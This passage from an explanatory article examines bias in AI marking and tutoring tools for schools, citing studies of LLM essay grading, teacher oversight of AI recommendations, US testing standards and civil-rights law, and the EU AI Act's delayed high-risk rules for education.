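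Some facts about students already reflect bias. Chalkbeat notes that Black students are more likely to receive harsh discipline for subjective offences such as "disruptive behavior", so a count of disciplinary incidents partly reflects how adults have treated a student. A draft essay or a list of mistakes on last week's quiz is a safer basis for advice about schoolwork.

**Telling the model to ignore style** did not prevent unequal marks in Jadhav and colleagues' study. Llama 3.3, for example, still marked essays in slang down by an average of 1.90 points out of 10. The researchers conclude that the bias lies too deep in the models for prompts to remove. That goes beyond their evidence, because they never ran the test without the instruction and so can't tell whether it reduced the penalty.

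The researchers also recommend limiting AI marking to objective subjects, where style made little difference. But in mathematics, the models' marks hardly correlated with the researchers' own (0.00 for Llama and −0.04 for Qwen), because nearly every answer got close to full marks. When almost all the marks are the same, they will show little bias even if the marking is poor.

The study didn't test an instruction to ignore race or family background. A teacher can usually delete the background from the prompt instead of adding such an instruction.

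**Editing by a teacher** works best on faults visible in a single text, such as a crude stereotype or a wrong answer. But the differences between behavior plans showed up only across a large sample, Torney told Chalkbeat. Expert reviewers miss faults too, as the Polish trial of test questions showed, although few of those faults involved group differences.

Lorié and Dadey argue that the value of human review depends on how much the reviewer relies on the AI. An experienced question writer can reject an AI draft and write a better one, but a teacher who gets an automatic recommendation based on a student's test answers can't check it properly without knowing how the system reached it. Lorié and Dadey suggest letting teachers ask for the basis of a recommendation and making it easy to choose something else. This is expert advice, not a trial result, but it suggests that schools should be wary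 of systems that ask teachers to approve recommendations they have no practical way to refuse.

For practice problems, a teacher can take names from a class-sized list and assign them to roles at random before asking for the text, which works better than editing it afterward. Over many problems, no group's names will then be given to the struggling student unusually often. The model may still describe characters differently depending on their names, so the teacher would have to check for that.

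Changing a model's training can reduce some biases, as Nadkarni and colleagues showed by swapping pronouns in OLMo 2's training text. The evidence on filtering training data and on post-training is much less consistent. Google told Chalkbeat that it uses diverse and representative training data, but that statement doesn't show whether doing so reduces bias.

Adamczyk and colleagues attribute the differences between models, including GPT-5.2's small label effects, to choices in training. That is plausible, but researchers can't tell which choice mattered by comparing finished products. A district can still run the same audit on two products and compare the results before it buys one.

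### Testing standards and American rules

The main professional rules for American tests are the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, which three associations of researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists publish jointly. The 2014 edition treats fairness as a foundation of testing, alongside validity and reliability. It calls on test makers to keep questions free of difficulty unrelated to what the test measures and to document the basis for automated scoring. These principles apply whether a person or a model wrote the question.

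The standards are not themselves law, but federal law requires the annual tests that states use for school accountability to be consistent with recognized professional standards. No comparable requirement applies to classroom quizzes.

State agencies have practical power over AI in these tests because they buy much of the work from vendors. Lorié and Dadey expect agencies to negotiate the use of AI through requests for proposals and changes to existing contracts. Their guide is advisory, but an agency could make it binding by writing it into a contract. For example, the agency could require evidence that automated marks agree with human ones and a separate check for each large group of students.

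Federal civil-rights laws also apply to schools that receive federal money, whatever software they use. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin, Title IX covers sex, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers disability. None of them sets a procedure for auditing a chatbot. A school that deliberately told a tool to treat students differently by race would clearly risk legal action. An accidental difference in praise would be much harder to turn into a legal case, partly because students don't see the feedback that someone from another group would have received for the same work. In August 2025, Chalkbeat reported that recent AI guidance from the US Department of Education had not directly addressed bias in these systems.

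### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies four educational uses of AI as high-risk: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education suits a person, and detecting forbidden behaviour during tests. Makers of these systems will have to examine their data for bias, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that a system already on the market by then will have to comply only if its maker substantially modifies it later. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, which may matter for many state schools. A marking tool that a private school buys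 in early 2027 might never come under these duties if it stays much the same.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), dated May 2026, show where it proposed to draw the line:

| Use of AI | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Marking tests that count toward a final grade | High-risk |
| Writing unit reports that teachers use to decide grades | High-risk |
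| Recommending to a school whether a student belongs in a beginner or advanced class | High-risk |
| Tutoring, feedback and exercises that adjust their difficulty | Not high-risk |
| Suggesting university courses to students for their own use | Not high-risk |
| Checking a teacher's exam for errors and unclear wording | Exempt if the substance and difficulty stay the same and the teacher decides |

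Much of the unequal text that researchers have found would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. A chatbot could recommend engineering to a young man and nursing to a young woman, or give poorer students simpler explanations, without being subject to those rules. Writing practice problems is not one of the four listed uses either.

The draft's treatment of adaptive tutoring is open to question. The Act covers the evaluation of learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process" (quoted in Media & Learning, 2026). The Commission reasons that tutoring systems generally make no final decision about a student's path. But a tutor that gives a student easier problems all year could affect which class she is ready for as much as one exam does. According to the Commission's page on the draft guidelines, the examples are not exhaustive and may be updated,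 so the treatment of tutoring could change.

The Act's transparency rule requires makers of text generators to mark output as artificial in a form that software can detect. Orrick reports that makers of generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark can help identify AI-generated text but doesn't show whether the text is fair.

The 2026 changes also make some fairness checks easier. Orrick explains that they widen the legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in AI systems. The use must be strictly necessary, and an organization must first consider whether less sensitive or synthetic data would do. Auditors usually don't need sensitive personal data for paired-prompt audits, where they invent the demographic labels, but they do need it to compare real students' marks by ethnicity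 or disability. The new provision permits such comparisons but doesn't require them.
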